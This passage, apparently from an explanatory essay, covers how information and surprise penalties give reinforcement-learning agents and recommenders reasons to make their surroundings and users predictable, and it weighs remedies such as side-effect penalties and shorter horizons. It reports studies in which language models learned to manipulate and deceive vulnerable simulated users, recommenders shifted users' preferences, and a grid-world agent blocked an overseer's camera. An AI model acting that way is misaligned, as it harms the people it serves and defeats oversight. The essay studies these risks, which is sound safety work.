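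| Freezes particles and a box, shoots monsters | IC2 | Changes in its beliefs | No |
| Switches off moving obstacles | PARL | Unpredictable next states | Yes, 0.05 |

The agents that reshaped their surroundings had little or no reward to lose, and no experiment has let an RPC agent give up reward to stop something it has to watch. The formula predicts that the agent would do so when the reward lost is below the threshold. A direct test would gradually increase the reward lost by using PARL's switch, for agents with and without the penalty, and record the point at which each stops using it.

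An agent also has to discover a change before it can plan it. In the haunted house, SMiRL agents didn't explore enough to reach the safe room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for rarely visited states. An information penalty can also discourage exploration, so some agents may never find the switch. This protection is weak because designers often add exploration bonuses to improve performance.

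Berseth and colleagues suggest that minimising surprise might reduce the harm from a badly designed reward by discouraging unusual behaviour. This could work against harmful acts that keep producing unfamiliar states. It works less well against a lasting change, such as a light that stays red for an hour, because the new state becomes familiar.

### Steadier office workers

An energy-pricing study shows what a surprise penalty might do when the unpredictable part of the environment is people. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, trained a controller to set hourly electricity prices in an office. Each step is one day. The controller receives the grid's prices and offers the workers its own, and the workers move their electricity use to cheaper hours. The controller's aim is to lower the total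 cost of the energy. (The paper prints the reward as the logarithm of that cost, without the minus sign the aim requires.)

Arnold and colleagues gave a controller an added SMiRL reward when a day's hourly energy use resembled that of earlier days. The consumers were simulated office workers, although the team was preparing for an experiment in a real building. With a weight of 0.12 on the SMiRL reward, energy use varied less from day to day throughout training. The controller reached the same final energy reward as a controller without the SMiRL reward in roughly 50,000 steps instead of 110,000.

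In their new routine, the workers used a lot of electricity just before the price peak. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that such surges would be bad for the grid on a large scale, but they attribute the surges to a cost missing from the simulation, not to SMiRL itself. SMiRL rewarded regular behaviour whether or not it helped the grid.

The formulas also imply how much higher an energy bill the controller would accept for more regular use. At a weight of 0.12, halving the typical day-to-day variation in a single hour's use adds 0.083 to the average daily reward. Because the energy reward is logarithmic, the controller would accept a bill almost 9% higher in exchange, or 19% higher at a weight of 0.25. It evidently did not accept a higher bill at 0.12, where the final energy reward was unchanged, but at 0.25 and above it did worse than the ordinary controller. Arnold and colleagues suggest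 that the larger weights hindered exploration. The controller may also have accepted higher bills in exchange for steadier use.

Setting prices is an open attempt to change behaviour, and steady prices may be easier to live with. A system is more worrying when people don't know that it benefits from making them predictable.

### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system does the second. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes.

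Their simplest test is a small case of reshaping. A system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now and removes the other number's whole variance from the next step's error.

Ordinary training almost never produced systems that gave up accuracy now to make later predictions easier, but population-based training often did. This method trains many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. A copy that makes this trade can therefore outperform the others and be copied, even if each copy's own training doesn't take the future into account.

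Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article raises users' interest in its topic, and users who like the top article return more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the mix of users faster and shifted their interests further. The simulation guarantees some shift under any training method, so the runs show only that population-based training increased it. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy.

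*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender that benefits more directly from making people predictable. The simulated users choose less randomly when they hold certain preferences, and a recommender can engage such users more. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved users far from their original preferences and gathered them in one region. It got 31% more engagement than a short-sighted recommender, which shifted users in the same direction but less. Its reward contained no penalty on bits or surprise, and making users predictable paid off only through higher engagement.

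Carroll, Dragan and colleagues chose a setting where manipulation would be advantageous, and they warn that real platforms may differ. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) gives a second simulated example, in which a standard algorithm learned to shift users' tastes in media.

Later work moved from recommenders to chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hide most of the harm.

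These models were rewarded for approval rather than predictability, so they are evidence that training can reward changing people, but not that an information penalty would. The size of the effect on real people is also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training on human feedback may reward manipulation, but finds limited evidence on how much more manipulative AI systems will become.

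### Keeping the penalty out of the reward

The simplest remedy is to put the information penalty only in the training loss, as Igl and colleagues did, so that when the agent plans, it doesn't count the bits it could save by jamming the light.

Putting the penalty in the loss instead of the reward works well when λ is small. At λ = 0.05 the agent still tracks the light almost perfectly, so it would gain practically nothing by jamming it. At λ = 0.5 it presses the right button only 80% of the time, and jamming the light would raise its task reward from 0.8 to 1 per step. The total gain would be up to 20 units, compared with 34 when the penalty is in the reward. A strong penalty in the loss can therefore still encourage the agent to change its surroundings, because it makes the agent less accurate.

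By moving the penalty, the designer also gives up planned steering, which is among the main safety benefits claimed for compression. The change also doesn't help with a recommender whose task reward itself depends on predictable users.

### Penalising side effects

A designer can instead penalise the agent for altering its surroundings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two established methods. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making desirable states harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation penalises actions that greatly change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Permanently jamming a light could count as a side effect under either method.

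The designer has to choose what to measure change against. If it is the starting state, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out. That would make the hazard worse, because the agent could reduce its penalty by jamming the light on its starting colour or by stopping people from moving the furniture. The paper instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent gets no penalty for doing nothing and is penalised only once for each action's effects.

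The agent incurs the side-effect penalty only once, so the penalty has to be large. To prevent the agent from jamming the light, the penalty and $K$ together must exceed $\lambda b/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 in the first example and 50 if γ is 0.999. A fixed penalty may be enough at one horizon and far too small at another, and RPC's information penalty per bit also changes during training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the weight on its penalty as the agent runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

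Carroll, Dragan and colleagues measured the loss caused by a penalty in their simulation. They scored the items each recommender led users to choose against three sets of preferences: the users' actual preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Actual preferences (engagement) | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
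|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty made the reinforcement-learning recommender much better as judged by users' original preferences, but cut engagement by 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, although it left engagement below that of the short-sighted recommender with no penalty.

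On a real platform, the designer would have to estimate how users' preferences would have changed otherwise. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested such estimates by learning a model of the users from past choices. A recommender trained in that model without the penalty had a combined score of 3.36, but the model estimated it at 7.17, greatly understating the harm. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so it could guide the choice between the two.

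A strict penalty can also leave an agent with nothing useful to do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues considered a rule that forbids an AI system from changing how people's preferences develop (*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, 2024). In most of their examples, the only policy that satisfied it was to do nothing.

Narrower rules may avoid that. *RLVP* (2026) reports that language-model agents trained with a penalty on harmful steps succeeded at their tasks with almost no violations and did not become passive. Designers have to write such rules in advance, so the rules might not cover a new way of jamming something. Two of the rules in *RLVP* required agents to check a precondition before acting and to read something before changing it, but an information penalty discourages such checks because they use bits.

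### Limiting what the agent can alter

If the agent cannot jam the light, the threshold doesn't matter. Removing such abilities may be the best remedy for a robot arm behind a fence, but other agents often need the actions that alter their surroundings. A delivery robot may have to close doors, and a recommender can't do its job without influencing what people see.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the benefit of reshaping instead. Their method, context swapping, rotates learners among several copies of the environment, so a learner has usually moved on before it can benefit from a change it made. This nearly eliminated the problem in their simple tests but did not work in the news simulation. It also requires many separate environments, so it can't be used for a household robot that stays with one family.

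When an agent is penalised for entropy or surprise, the designer can leave people out of the state. The agent then has no direct reason to make them predictable. But the penalty also no longer covers any disturbance the agent causes them, so their protection depends entirely on the task reward.

People can also limit an agent's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that users who know content affects them can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less of it. These users lose some of their enjoyment of the service, and the approach depends on them noticing the influence.

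### Shortening the horizon

Since the threshold is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts it by a factor of ten. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a related result about influence on people. In a simplified setting where preference changes are permanent, a system with a long enough horizon will change someone's preferences if doing so leads to a higher average reward per step. In one of their examples, a system first shows a man conspiracy theories, which he dislikes, and loses 100 in reward. The theories change his views, and he then rates each further one at 100. From the third step on, the total reward is higher with the influence than without it.

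*MONA* provides experimental support. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a short horizon and supplied foresight by having an overseer judge how useful each action would be later. In one grid world, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, while agents that optimised one step at a time did not.

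Farquhar and colleagues say their method will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, since the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. When the overseer's judgements were less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. The method also can't prevent harmful actions that earn reward in a single step.

A short planning horizon can also create problems. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now but makes users lose trust later. A system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

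Designers may also try to make an agent short-sighted and fail. In another test by Krueger and colleagues, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. An agent with γ set to 0 should never cooperate, yet in three of five runs a standard algorithm cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperation came just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were high. The algorithm therefore attributed the benefit of the earlier action to the present one.

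One compromise is to discount the information penalty more steeply than the task reward. PARL already trains separate critics for reward and entropy, so this looks feasible. With a discount of 0.9 on the penalty and 0.99 on the reward, the agent would give up only 0.5 in reward to avoid watching the light, while still planning 100 steps ahead for its task. None of the experiments tried this. The steeper discount would also weaken the incentive for safe steering, because a car choosing a quiet road would count only the attention it saved over the next ten or so steps.
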